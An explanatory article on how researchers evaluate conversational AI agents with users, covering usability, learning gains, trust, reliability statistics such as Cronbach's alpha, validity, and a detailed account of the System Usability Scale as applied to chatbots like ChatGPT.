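# Human-centred evaluation of conversational AI agents: usability scales, learning gains and perceived trustworthiness

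## What is measured, and what makes a measure good

Human-centred evaluation of conversational AI agents is the study of how well they serve their users. A conversational agent is a program that people use by exchanging text or speech with it over several turns, and a chatbot is the text kind. Most new agents run on large language models, which produce fluent answers on almost any subject, and people consult them about schoolwork, illness and computer security. Developers can test such a model on its own, with a bank of questions and an answer key, but human-centred evaluation needs users. Researchers ask people what they thought of an agent, measure what they know or can do after using it, or watch how they act on its answers. *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents* (2026), a review of 127 studies, calls the asking "inquiry" and the watching "testing",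 and separates both from inspection, in which experts check a system against guidelines.

A single experiment can measure both how well people do on a test and how they rate the system they studied with. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) analysed data from 124 people in the United States who had majored in biology and who studied meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three systems: a chatbot that answered from a biology textbook in text and pictures, the same chatbot without the pictures, or a search tool that highlighted passages in the textbook. Everyone took a ten-question test on cell division, watched a 15-minute teaching video, studied with the assigned system for 15 to 25 minutes and took a ten-question test on meiosis. Then they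 rated the system on seven questions, such as how easy it was to navigate and whether it made them think.

| System | People | Mean score before (of 10) | Mean score after (of 10) | Mean minutes of use | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, text and pictures | 42 | 6.92 | 7.24 | 17.6 | 7.3 |
| Chatbot, text only | 41 | 6.91 | 6.55 | 18.0 | 8.3 |
| Textbook search | 41 | 6.98 | 6.77 | 17.6 | 5.3 |

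The text-only chatbot group's average fell from 6.91 to 6.55, but this doesn't show that the group forgot anything, because the two tests differed. The opening test covered cell division in general and had three questions about pictures, while the closing test covered meiosis and had seven. Comparing the groups' closing scores is sounder. On the closing test, the picture chatbot group scored 0.69 points higher than the text-only group, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.010). The gaps between the search tool and either chatbot were small enough to be chance.

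People found both chatbots easier to navigate and more engaging than the search tool, and rated the two chatbots about the same, even though users of the text-only chatbot had the lowest average test score. Taneja and colleagues suspect that these users mistook ease for learning. That may be right, but the ratings cannot establish it because none of the seven rating questions asked people how much they thought they had learned. The final test also relied heavily on pictures, which favours the system that displayed them. That is fair for testing whether people understood the diagrams in a textbook, but less fair for testing whether they understood meiosis by any route.

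### Usability, learning, trust and reliance

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed and confirmed in 2023, defines usability more broadly than the common sense of "ease of use". It defines usability as the extent to which particular people can use a system to reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve those goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time, effort or money, relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment.

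The goal in the meiosis experiment was to learn, so the closing test is evidence about effectiveness and the ratings about satisfaction. Study time is nearly useless as a measure of efficiency, because the software kept everybody studying for at least 15 minutes and moved them on after 25. The ISO definition also makes usability an outcome of use, and explicitly not an attribute of the product. A usability score therefore describes a chatbot with particular users and a particular task, and the same chatbot could score well when used for poetry and badly when used for cell biology.

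Most questionnaires measure perceived usability, which is how easy and satisfying users say a system is. User experience is broader, and ISO defines it as all the perceptions and responses that come from using a system or expecting to use it, including emotions, beliefs and preferences. A person can therefore have a user experience of a chatbot before using it.

Learning is a lasting change in what a person knows or can do. A learning gain is the improvement in test scores from before teaching to after it. Performance while using the agent is different from learning, since the agent may have done the work.

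Trust is a user's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Perceived trustworthiness is how far the user judges the agent to have qualities that would justify trust, such as competence and honesty, and actual trustworthiness is how far the agent has those qualities. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output. Calibration is how well trust or reliance matches actual trustworthiness. A user can rely on an agent without trusting it much. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that give advice on cybersecurity policy, takes its title from a user who followed advice they knew was wrong.

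### From an answer to a score

Trust and satisfaction are constructs, which psychologists cannot observe directly and must infer from what people say or do. The usual instrument is a set of items, which are statements that a person rates on a scale of agreement. In *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* by Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025), one item for trust reads "I can rely on", followed by the agent's name. Respondents rate it on a seven-point scale from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree), with 0 for neither. For items where agreement counts against the agent, the researcher multiplies the answer by −1 before averaging the answers for the construct. An answer of 2 to "I can rely on" is a measure of the person's attitude, so researchers have to observe the person's behaviour to find out whether they rely on the agent.

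*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng et al., 2018) cites evidence that rating scales with five to seven points give more consistent answers than scales with two or three, and that the gain levels off after seven. Using several items also makes scores more consistent. The answer to a single item depends on its wording and on how carefully the person read it, and averaging several answers removes some of that effect.

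Classical test theory puts this idea into an equation:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the score a researcher observes, $T$ is the true score and $E$ is random error. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021) follows the standard definition of $T$ as the average score a person would get over endless independent repetitions of the same measurement. Suppose a user would average 1.4 on a trust scale if a researcher could wipe the user's memory before each of many repetitions. If the user scores 2.0 today, today's error is 0.6. The name "true score" is slightly misleading because the 1.4 is true only for this questionnaire under these conditions. It includes the user's opinion of the chatbot and anything else that stays constant, such as a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements.

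The theory assumes that errors average zero and have no correlation with true scores. The variance of the observed scores, which measures how much people differ, then splits cleanly in two, and reliability is the share that belongs to true scores:

$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

A reliability of 0.75 means that three quarters of the variance in people's scores reflects stable differences between them. Reliability is a property of the scores in a particular group. If a chatbot is so good that everyone likes it nearly equally, the true-score variance $\sigma_T^2$ shrinks, and the same questionnaire with the same amount of error becomes less reliable.

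### Cronbach's alpha

Since nobody can wipe memories, researchers estimate reliability from a single sitting, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total score,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

If three items have variances that add up to 3 and their total score has a variance of 6, Cronbach's alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Bland and Altman (1997) explain in *Statistics notes* that the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances only when the items are unrelated. If the three items were unrelated, the total would have a variance of 3 and alpha would be 0. If they were copies of each other, each with a variance of 1, the total would have a variance of 9 and alpha would be 1. Three items with a variance of 1 each give a total variance of 6 when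 each pair correlates at 0.5.

Bland and Altman regard reliability values of 0.7 to 0.8 as satisfactory for comparing groups, but they want at least 0.90 for judging an individual. The three-item example shows why the standards differ. If its reliability is 0.75, a quarter of the variance of 6 is error. The typical error in one person's total is then about 1.2 points, half the typical difference between people (about 2.4). In the average of 40 people's totals, the error falls to about 0.2 points.

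Sijtsma and Pfadt stress that alpha is a lower bound on reliability when errors are uncorrelated, and that it equals the reliability only when the items' true scores differ by no more than a constant. They illustrate the gap with a deliberately absurd test that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Reliability is high because a repeat measurement would give nearly the same total, but alpha is close to 0 because the parts are unrelated.

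Researchers more often make the opposite mistake and take a high alpha as proof that a questionnaire measures one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has five items about ease of use and five about trust, and items correlate at 0.7 within each set but not at all between sets. If each item has a variance of 1, the total score has a variance of 38, and alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/38), or about 0.82. That is satisfactory by the usual standard, even though the total score mixes two unrelated constructs. Adding items also raises alpha. With every pair of items correlated at 0.5, three items give an alpha of 0.75 and ten give 0.91. Cortina (1993) demonstrated both effects with hypothetical tests in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, and Panayides, in *Coefficient Alpha*, found high values in real educational tests that had several dimensions.

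Alpha reflects how strongly a scale's items vary together, whatever the cause. A high alpha therefore doesn't show what the scale measures, even if the scale has only one dimension. Three rewordings of "the chatbot was easy to use" will produce nearly identical answers and an excellent alpha, but they cover only a small part of usability. Participants' politeness towards the researchers would also make answers agree.

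Test-retest reliability is the consistency of scores over time. The same people answer the same questionnaire on two occasions, and the researcher correlates the two sets of scores. A correlation near zero indicates that the scores are not stable. With conversational agents, a low correlation may come from a poor questionnaire, but it may also arise because the developer updated the model, the second conversation differed from the first, or the user had practice. Where people score transcripts or essays, researchers also check whether different raters give the same marks. They report this agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

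### Validity

Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct, so a score can be valid for one interpretation but not another. For example, the ratings of the text-only chatbot are decent evidence that people found it easy to navigate, but poor evidence that it taught them meiosis.

Content validity means that the items cover the construct and nothing else. Boateng and colleagues advise researchers to ask experts, typically five to seven, to review draft items, and to ask members of the target population to talk through how they arrive at their answers. Items can miss part of the construct. For example, the 2026 review of health care agents found that the System Usability Scale, a short general-purpose questionnaire, was the most common instrument in its 127 studies, and warned that it may not capture conversational quality.

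Questionnaire items can also measure something other than what they are meant to. In a three-person pilot for the cybersecurity study, the researchers avoided the word "trust" so as not to reveal their purpose. They inferred it from whether participants thought they had completed the task, could follow the instructions and found the feedback helpful. The chatbots invented some directions for navigating Windows, and participants failed to finish some tasks. This affected their trust scores, which partly reflected trouble with Windows. For the main study, the researchers added a direct question about whether the instructions were trustworthy.

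Correlations provide other evidence of validity. Convergent validity is a strong correlation with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is a weak one with measures of different constructs. A new trust questionnaire that correlated at 0.9 with an established usability scale would probably be measuring usability rather than trust. Criterion validity is a relationship between the score and an outcome it should be related to, measured either at the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive). For a trust questionnaire, an obvious criterion is whether people go on to rely on the agent. Boateng and colleagues add that a good criterion may not exist, which may be why most validation studies don't test concurrent validity.

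Another way to check a measure is to compare groups that ought to score differently. To validate a questionnaire on water insecurity in Kenya, Boateng and colleagues compared households with and without *E. coli* in their drinking water. As expected, the households with contaminated water scored higher. A researcher could check a measure of a conversational agent in the same way, by giving some users a deliberately bad version and comparing their scores with those of other users.

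Comparisons over time raise a related problem when the two scores measure different things. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that 60 people's trust rose from 3.57 before they used a chatbot to 3.85 afterwards. The first score measured their trust in automation in general, using a slightly modified form of the questionnaire, and the second measured their trust in that one chatbot. The difference of 0.28 is statistically significant, but it does not show that anyone's trust increased, because people may have trusted this chatbot more than automation in general from the start.

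### Factor analysis

Factor analysis would separate the ten-item mixture of ease and trust, which has an alpha of 0.82, into two factors with five items each. A factor is a group of items whose answers vary together, which researchers take as a sign of one underlying construct. Exploratory factor analysis looks for a small number of factors that could account for the correlations among the items. Each item receives a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the two. Boateng and colleagues report the common advice to keep items that load at 0.40 or more. A loading below 0.30 means the factor explains less than a tenth of the item's variance, since 0.3 squared is 0.09.

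In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, usually setting all other loadings to zero, and then tests how well this model reproduces the observed correlations, ideally with new respondents. If two items load at 0.6 and 0.7 on the same factor, the model implies that they correlate at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the observed correlation is 0.50, the model's estimate is too low by 0.08.

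Three indices summarize the misses over the whole questionnaire. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical size of a miss, and the usual threshold is 0.08 or less. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) estimates the model's misfit in the wider population per degree of freedom, so adding adjustable parts does not by itself improve the score. Values up to 0.06 count as good and values above 0.10 as poor. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers look for 0.95 or more. These cut-offs are conventions. Meeting all of them shows that the items group as predicted, but researchers must still judge from the items' content what to call the group.

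Factor analysis also needs more people than most chatbot experiments recruit. Boateng and colleagues suggest, as rules of thumb, ten respondents per item or 200 to 300 in all, and the meiosis experiment had 124. In practice, researchers borrow a questionnaire that others have validated, often with a different kind of system. They then need measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the construct in the same way in both settings, but few small studies can check this.

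### Effect size

A difference of 0.69 points on a ten-question test is hard to judge without knowing how much people differ anyway. An effect size supplies that by expressing the difference in standard deviations. The most common version, Cohen's $d$, is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The picture-chatbot group in the meiosis experiment averaged 7.24 with a standard deviation of 1.15, and the text-only group averaged 6.55 with 1.11. The pooled standard deviation is 1.13, so

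$$d = \frac{7.24 - 6.55}{1.13} \approx 0.61$$

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the picture chatbot did better than about 73% of the people with the text-only one. This estimate is imprecise because the groups were small. An approximate 95% interval for the effect size runs from 0.17 to 1.05, which is from slight to very large. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect, because with enough participants even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

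When an experiment has more than two groups, researchers often report eta squared, the share of the variance in scores associated with group membership. By convention, about 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Taneja and colleagues report 0.07 for the closing test, 0.09 for ease of navigation and 0.12 for engagement.

Reliability affects all of these figures. Random error spreads scores out without changing the expected difference between group averages, so it increases the standard deviation and lowers $d$. On a test with a reliability of 0.75, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations in true scores appears as 0.70 × √0.75, or about 0.61. Two trials of equally good tutors can therefore produce different effect sizes just because one used a noisier test.

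## The System Usability Scale applied to chatbots

Researchers usually measure how usable people find a chatbot with the System Usability Scale (SUS), a questionnaire of ten statements. *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents* reviewed 127 studies and found that 91 used it. In *SUS*, a 2013 retrospective, John Brooke recalls writing the scale for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, whose main office product combined email, word processing and diaries. The scale had to be short because each customer who visited his laboratory had about half an hour for the briefing, tasks and discussion, and few people wanted a long form at the end of a frustrating session. Brooke also needed numbers that would persuade managers to pay for improvements. He gave the scale to colleagues to use freely in 1986 and published it in 1996.

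Brooke started with 50 statements when developing the System Usability Scale. Twenty people from his engineering group, from secretaries to systems programmers, rated all 50 for two programs, one that everybody found very easy and one that even highly skilled users found almost impossible to use. Brooke kept ten statements whose ratings correlated strongly with each other (absolute values of 0.7 to 0.9). These statements therefore distinguish well between an easy program and a very difficult one. Distinguishing between two easy programs is harder, which matters for chatbots because most are easy to use for anyone who can type.

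*System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a university catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, notes that Brooke's 1996 paper reported no reliability figure, validity test or factor analysis. *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean* (Bangor, Kortum and Miller, 2009) reports a reliability of 0.91 (Cronbach's alpha) from 2,324 questionnaires and 206 usability tests. *The System Usability Scale* (Lewis, 2018), a review of earlier research, lists values from 0.83 to 0.97 for the English version and an average of about 0.81 for translations. These values partly reflect how Brooke chose the statements, which correlated with one another at 0.34 to 0.69 in Bangor and colleagues' data.

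### Scoring one questionnaire

The person rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and even-numbered ones unfavourable. Suppose someone has just used a chatbot and gives these ratings:

| No. | Sense of the statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
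| 3 | It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | I would need a technical person's help | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Its functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | I had to learn a lot before I could start | 2 | 3 |

A favourable statement earns the rating minus 1, and an unfavourable one earns 5 minus the rating, so every statement contributes between 0 and 4 points. With $r_i$ as the rating of statement $i$,

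$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(r_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-r_i)\right]$$

The points in the table add up to 32, so the score is 2.5 × 32 = 80. The multiplier raises the maximum from 40 points to 100. Brooke admits that the reason was marketing, because managers understood a scale from 0 to 100 more readily than one from 10 to 50, and improvements looked bigger on it.

If a person leaves a statement blank, the researcher enters a 3. The researcher can also drop a statement that makes no sense for the product and multiply the points by 100/36 instead of 2.5. For example, the first statement doesn't suit a chatbot that people use once to report a stolen bank card. Lewis describes a test on 9,156 questionnaires in which every possible nine-statement version gave an average within one point of the full scale. The statements overlap so much that no single one affects the average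 much.

### What a score of 80 means

A System Usability Scale score of 80 means that a person's answers earned 32 of the 40 available points. It does not mean that 80% of users were satisfied, that the person completed 80% of the tasks, or that the chatbot is better than 80% of other systems. A score of 50 is well below the average of 69.5 across 3,463 questionnaires that Bangor and colleagues had collected, and fewer than 5% of their 273 studies averaged below 50.

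In one study, 964 people rated a product's user-friendliness on a seven-word scale straight after the ten SUS statements, so that the scores could be matched to words. People who chose "good" had an average SUS score of 71.4 (standard deviation 11.6), and those who chose "excellent" averaged 85.5 (standard deviation 10.4). A score of 80 is slightly closer to the "excellent" average, but scores vary enough that plenty of people who score a product at 80 would call it only good. People who chose "OK" averaged 50.9, far below the score of a typical product, yet some project teams took the word to mean that nothing needed fixing.

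Bangor and colleagues also suggested school grades, with 90 and above an A and 80 to 89 a B. Jeff Sauro and James Lewis objected that almost no product could earn an A that way, and built a curved scale from the results of 446 studies. It is centred on the average study score of 68, a C. A score from 74.1 to 77.1 is a B, 78.9 to 80.7 is an A−, and anything above 84 is an A+. On this scale 80 earns an A−, which is higher than about 85% of the studies.

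That grade applies to a group's average score, but the example has only one respondent, and individual scores vary more than averages do. In Bangor and colleagues' data, 18% of questionnaires scored below 50, compared with fewer than 5% of study averages, and very high scores must also be more common among individuals. The adjectives are a better guide to a single questionnaire because they come from individual respondents.

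Reference values for particular products are often more useful than either scale. Lewis lists averages from a survey of more than 1,000 users: 56.5 for Excel, 76.2 for Word, 81.8 for Amazon and 92.7 for Google search. A spreadsheet should not be expected to score as high as a search engine, and he recommends comparing a product with its competitors as well as with the general grades. A chatbot's competitors are hard to identify because it looks like a search box, but people use it for work they once did in Word. The curved grades are also based on data from about 2011, before today's chatbots existed, and a later collection of 166 studies had a slightly higher average of 70.8.

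### Favourable and unfavourable statements

Brooke alternated the direction of the statements so that people would have to read them. The scoring rule also protects against some careless answers, since anyone who gives all ten statements the same rating scores exactly 50. If an overly agreeable person rates everything one point higher than they really think, the 12.5 points they gain on the favourable statements are cancelled by the 12.5 they lose on the others.

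The alternation also causes mistakes. Sauro and Lewis estimated that about 17% of the standard questionnaires in one of their surveys contained respondent errors, and they found scoring errors in three of 27 data sets donated by other researchers. If the respondent in the example had missed that statement 8 was unfavourable and answered 4 instead of 2, the score would have been 75. A researcher who scored the original answers without reversing any of the five unfavourable statements would have reported 50.

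Sauro and Lewis therefore wrote an all-positive version, in which "unnecessarily complex" becomes "simple" and "cumbersome" becomes "intuitive". This prevents both kinds of mistake but removes the protection against people who tend to agree with every statement. Someone who answers 5 to every item now scores 100, and answering one point too high on each item adds 25 points. The evidence suggests that this seldom matters in practice. In a survey of 213 people about seven websites, the average was 52.2 on the standard version and 49.3 on the positive one. The difference could be due to chance, and a tendency to agree would have made the positive version's average higher. Kortum, Acemyan and Oswald (2021), in *Is It Time to Go Positive?*, gave the standard version to 268 people and the positive version to 698, covering 20 products, and concluded that researchers can compare scores from the two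 versions directly.

The unfavourable statements also led to a dispute about what the scale measures. In 2009 Lewis and Sauro found that statements 4 and 10, about needing help and needing to learn, formed a separate factor, which they named learnability. An Italian group found the same pattern in its own data, and researchers began to report separate scores for learnability and usability. Later analyses repeatedly failed to reproduce the result. In *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* (2017), Lewis and Sauro pooled over 9,000 questionnaires. They found two factors, but these separated the statements by wording, favourable from unfavourable.

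A split like that can appear when some people misread negative statements or respond to them differently, and it carries no information about the product. Lewis and Sauro now advise treating the scale as a measure of one thing. They allow that statements 4 and 10 might still separate in some settings, because these had the strongest loadings among the negative statements. Still, anyone who reports a learnability score for a chatbot is relying on a result that Lewis and Sauro first published and no longer recommend using.

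### Scores for ChatGPT and the number of people

Swacha, Radliński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of Sample Size and Respondent Characteristics on Usability Measurement*, gave the all-positive version of the scale to students at four universities in Poland, Portugal and Germany in April 2025. The students rated ChatGPT from their own experience, without a set task. The 231 usable questionnaires averaged 75.67, which is a B on the curved grading scale and "good" on the adjective scale. Cronbach's alpha was 0.868.

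That alpha is probably slightly inflated. The researchers asked the students to answer twice, between a few hours and a week apart, and excluded those whose two sets of answers differed by more than one point per statement on average. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but it removes the least consistent respondents. The sample was also unusual, since 192 of the 231 studied computer science.

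Swacha and colleagues then used their data to measure how inaccurate a small study can be. They drew 10,000 random samples of each size from the 231 questionnaires and calculated the average distance between a sample's score and 75.67. The right-hand column below is estimated from those distances, assuming that sample averages follow a bell curve, in which case 95% of them fall within about two and a half times the average distance.

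| People in the sample | Average error (points) | Approximate 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.55 | ±14 |
| 14 | 3.29 | ±8 |
| 25 | 2.52 | ±6 |
| 100 | 1.27 | ±3 |

Quadrupling the sample halves the error, as the figures for 25 and 100 people show. Since a B covers only three points, a study of 25 students could easily have given ChatGPT a B− or a B+, and a study of five could have given it almost any grade from a D to an A+. These figures include only random sampling error, and a larger sample would not correct the bias from recruiting unrepresentative participants.

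Many usability researchers believe that 12 people are enough for a System Usability Scale study. The number comes from a 2004 experiment by Thomas Tullis and Jacqueline Stetson, in which 123 employees of a financial company rated two finance websites. Random subsamples of 12 always gave the same winner as the full group, and Brooke cites the experiment as showing that 8 to 12 users give reliable results. Swacha and colleagues object that the two sites scored about 50 and 73, a gap visible in almost any sample, and that finding the better of two very different sites is much easier than estimating a score. They consider 14 people adequate when the same group compares two versions of a product, and recommend at least 100 for a score that others will use as a benchmark.

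Few published scores for ChatGPT meet that standard. Swacha and colleagues collected seven:

| What people used ChatGPT for | Country | People | SUS score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions | Saudi Arabia | 194 | 64.52 | 0.76 |
| General use by students | Indonesia | 121 | 67.44 | 0.61 |
| Physics questions | Germany | 27 | 73.05 | not given |
| Academic writing | Finland | 50 | 76.25 | not given |
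| Analysing interviews and other texts | Slovenia | 85 | 79.03 | 0.85 |
| Clinical questions | Germany | 40 | 83.38 | 0.72 |
| Environmental education | China | 10 | 87.50 | not given |

The scores run from a C− to an A+. The highest comes from ten people, so chance could account for much of it. Chance cannot explain the 14.5-point gap between the Saudi study, with 194 people, and the Slovenian study, with 85. If scores in those two studies varied as much as the students' scores did, the margins of error are only about two and three points.

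The studies differed in their tasks, questionnaires and models. The physics study used UMUX-LITE, a two-item questionnaire whose results researchers can convert to the SUS scale. The Saudi health workers rated ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, while the German clinical study concerned GPT-4. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so a score for "ChatGPT" is hard to interpret without a date and a version.

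The alphas of 0.61 to 0.76 are also well below the usual 0.9, and 0.61 would not meet Bland and Altman's standard even for comparing groups. The alphas may be low because participants made mistakes on the unfavourable statements, as those three studies used the original wording, or because participants differed little in their opinions.

### Familiarity and novelty

The students who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher usability scores, with a correlation of 0.41. Familiarity with ChatGPT (0.28) and with other chatbots (0.21) correlated more weakly with the score. Swacha and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, country or subject of study, though some of those groups were small.

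The correlation with use may arise because practice makes a chatbot easier to use, or because people who found it easy from the start use it more often. People who disliked ChatGPT may also have stopped using it, and the researchers excluded anyone who had never used it. The questionnaire itself contributes to the correlation, because its first statement is about wanting to use the system frequently, and a daily user will naturally agree. Whatever the cause, a researcher who recruits enthusiasts will get a higher score for the same chatbot. The pattern also occurs outside AI. In a survey of 262 users of two related software products, those with the most experience gave scores about 15% higher, and Lewis advises researchers to record experience and control for it whenever they compare scores.

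Novelty might have the opposite effect: a chatbot could impress people in the first week and irritate them by the fourth. To detect that, researchers would have to give the scale to the same people several times over weeks, keep the chatbot unchanged, and track who dropped out. Of the 127 studies of health care agents in the 2026 review, 84 collected data at a single point in time, so they cannot address the question. Only 44 met the reviewers' criterion for continuous and prolonged use, and the longest study followed people for 24 weeks.

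*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to practise mindfulness for 30 days with one of three tools: a set of web pages, the same pages plus a general chatbot, or a chatbot tailored to dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people to manage strong emotions. The 42 who finished rated their tool on the scale once, after the 30 days. The web pages averaged 69.50, the general chatbot 76.73 and the tailored chatbot 73.39. These differences were not significant and, with about 14 people in each group, could easily be due to chance. Because there was no rating in the first week, even a 30-day trial could not show whether scores rose or fell with use.

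Participants in the trial were supposed to practise at least four times a week. The general chatbot had the highest usability score but the lowest adherence, at 42% of weeks, compared with 53% for the web pages and 71% for the tailored chatbot. The groups were too small to establish a pattern, but the reported wish to use a system frequently, which is the subject of the scale's first statement, evidently does not always lead to frequent use.

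Even within a single session, how long people use a system before rating it may affect the score. Brooke describes research by Sauro in which people who had seen a system for five or six seconds gave it much the same score as people who had used it for a long time. People who had used it for about ten minutes, roughly the length of many chatbot experiments, gave a different score, and Sauro had no explanation for this.

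### Text, voice and age

The 2026 review is the largest collection of SUS scores for conversational agents in health care and sorts them by agent type and user age. An embodied agent has a visible body or face, sometimes in virtual reality. Older adults here are people over 65. Each cell gives the median score, with the number of results in brackets.

| Type of agent | All users | Adults | Older adults |
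|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.70 (58) | 79.50 (51) | 64.05 (6) |
| Voice | 69.55 (18) | 72.10 (13) | 59.69 (5) |
| Embodied | 72.79 (26) | 74.41 (18) | 63.75 (8) |
| All types | not given | 77.45 (82) | 63.56 (19) |

Text agents scored significantly higher than the other two types. The reviewers suggest this is because people are used to messaging apps, can reread earlier messages and can answer at their own pace, while misheard words and background noise cause problems for voice agents. These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies tested them. Most of the results come from separate studies with different patients, tasks and countries, so they are a poor basis for predicting what would happen if a hospital added voice to its chatbot.

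Age explains a little of the gap. About one in ten of the text results came from older adults, compared with more than a quarter of the voice and embodied results, and older adults gave lower scores to all three types. Text leads voice by 9.2 points overall, but by 7.4 points among younger adults.

The difference between age groups is larger than the difference between types of agent. Overall, the median score in studies of older adults was 14 points lower, the difference between a B+ and a C−. Bangor and colleagues had found only a small decline with age across a general collection of products with users aged 18 to 81. Lewis mentions this decline in one passage but in another counts the same data as showing no effect of age. The larger gap for health care agents may reflect unfamiliarity with chatbots, poorer sight and hearing, or the harder circumstances in which researchers tend to study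 older people. The effects of these factors cannot be separated using the review's data. Still, a developer who tests a health chatbot on students should not expect the same score from patients of 75.

The review tabulates 102 results across the three types, but only 91 studies used the scale, so some studies must have supplied more than one score. One of its tables gives a range of SUS scores from 51.4 to 93.8 and another gives 30.13 to 97.00, with no explanation, so neither range is reliable enough to quote. Median scores are less affected by a few extreme values. Most samples were small, with a median of 30 people for text agents and 18 for embodied ones. The reviewers identify only six studies whose agents used large language models, so the median scores mainly reflect older, more scripted systems.

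Children's answers to the scale can be hard to interpret. In *SUStory*, Chen, Markopoulos and Hu (2024) asked five children to use a text chatbot and a voice chatbot, both of which kept a sleep diary, and then fill in a version of the scale with simpler wording. Both chatbots scored above 90, although the children said they preferred the voice chatbot. Most of the answers were 1s and 5s, and the children gave 65% of their answers in under four seconds, about the time a ten-year-old needs to read the statement.

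Chen and colleagues then turned the questionnaire into a board game in which each answer helps a duckling become a swan. Thirty-five children aged eight to twelve took longer over their answers and used the middle of the scale more. But the children rated only one chatbot, so it is still unclear whether the game would have revealed the preference that the form missed.

### What the ten statements leave out

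The scale has no statement about whether the chatbot gave true answers, understood the question, remembered what the user had told it or stayed on the subject.

Six of the ten statements (2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 10) are about complexity, ease, help and learning. If a chatbot is just a text box, someone who sends messages every day has good reason to give all six the best possible rating, which gives 60 points. Suppose the same person is neutral on the other four, with no strong wish to use the chatbot again or confidence in it. Those answers add 20 points, for a total of 80. This is the same score as the respondent's in the example, and as a study average it would be graded A−.

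The four remaining statements relate more closely to the quality of the conversation, but people can read them in different ways. "Too much inconsistency" could refer to a chatbot that contradicts itself or to buttons that move around the screen. Confidence in "using the system" could mean confidence in typing a question or in believing the reply. The statement about functions fitting together suits an office suite better than a program with one function. The researcher sees only the total, so cannot tell which meaning a person had in mind.

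Bad answers can still lower the SUS score. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reflect on four of their own laboratory studies of in-car voice assistants and image generators. They report that SUS ratings moved with the system's invented answers, its delays and the variation in its output, and not with the design of the interface. They did not run an experiment to isolate each cause. If they are right, a developer with a poor score may redesign a good interface when the model is the cause. Park and colleagues recommend logging delays and invented answers in every session so that researchers can trace a low rating to its source.

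Their observation is also limited because people can only mark down the errors they notice. Someone who believes a fluent but false answer about their medication has no reason to rate the chatbot lower. Other questionnaires are meant to cover what the scale leaves out. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), for example, collects users' impressions of how unreliable a language model's answers are, though nobody has yet checked its scores against an objective count of errors.

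Some researchers have concluded that conversational agents need their own standard questionnaire. In *Usability Assessment of Conversational Agents in Healthcare*, Denecke and May (2022) found 34 usability evaluations among the health studies they reviewed. Only one used a questionnaire designed for speech interfaces. The rest used general tools, including the SUS in four cases, or questions the researchers had written themselves. Denecke and May cite an earlier comparison in which the SUS and similar tools were less accurate for chatbots than for other software.

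Brooke had already answered a similar complaint about websites and mobile phones. He chose the individual statements because people gave extreme answers to them when a system was very good or very bad, not because they described a product's features. Only the total score has a meaning, and it measures how usable people think the system is. Researchers have to measure separately whether users get the right result, and the method differs for every task. In his own laboratory, video recordings showed what had gone wrong. Opinions can be compared across technologies, but not if the questionnaire is written for only one of them. His example is a bank that must choose between a website and a voice system for checking an account, where a questionnaire written for either one would be useless for the other.

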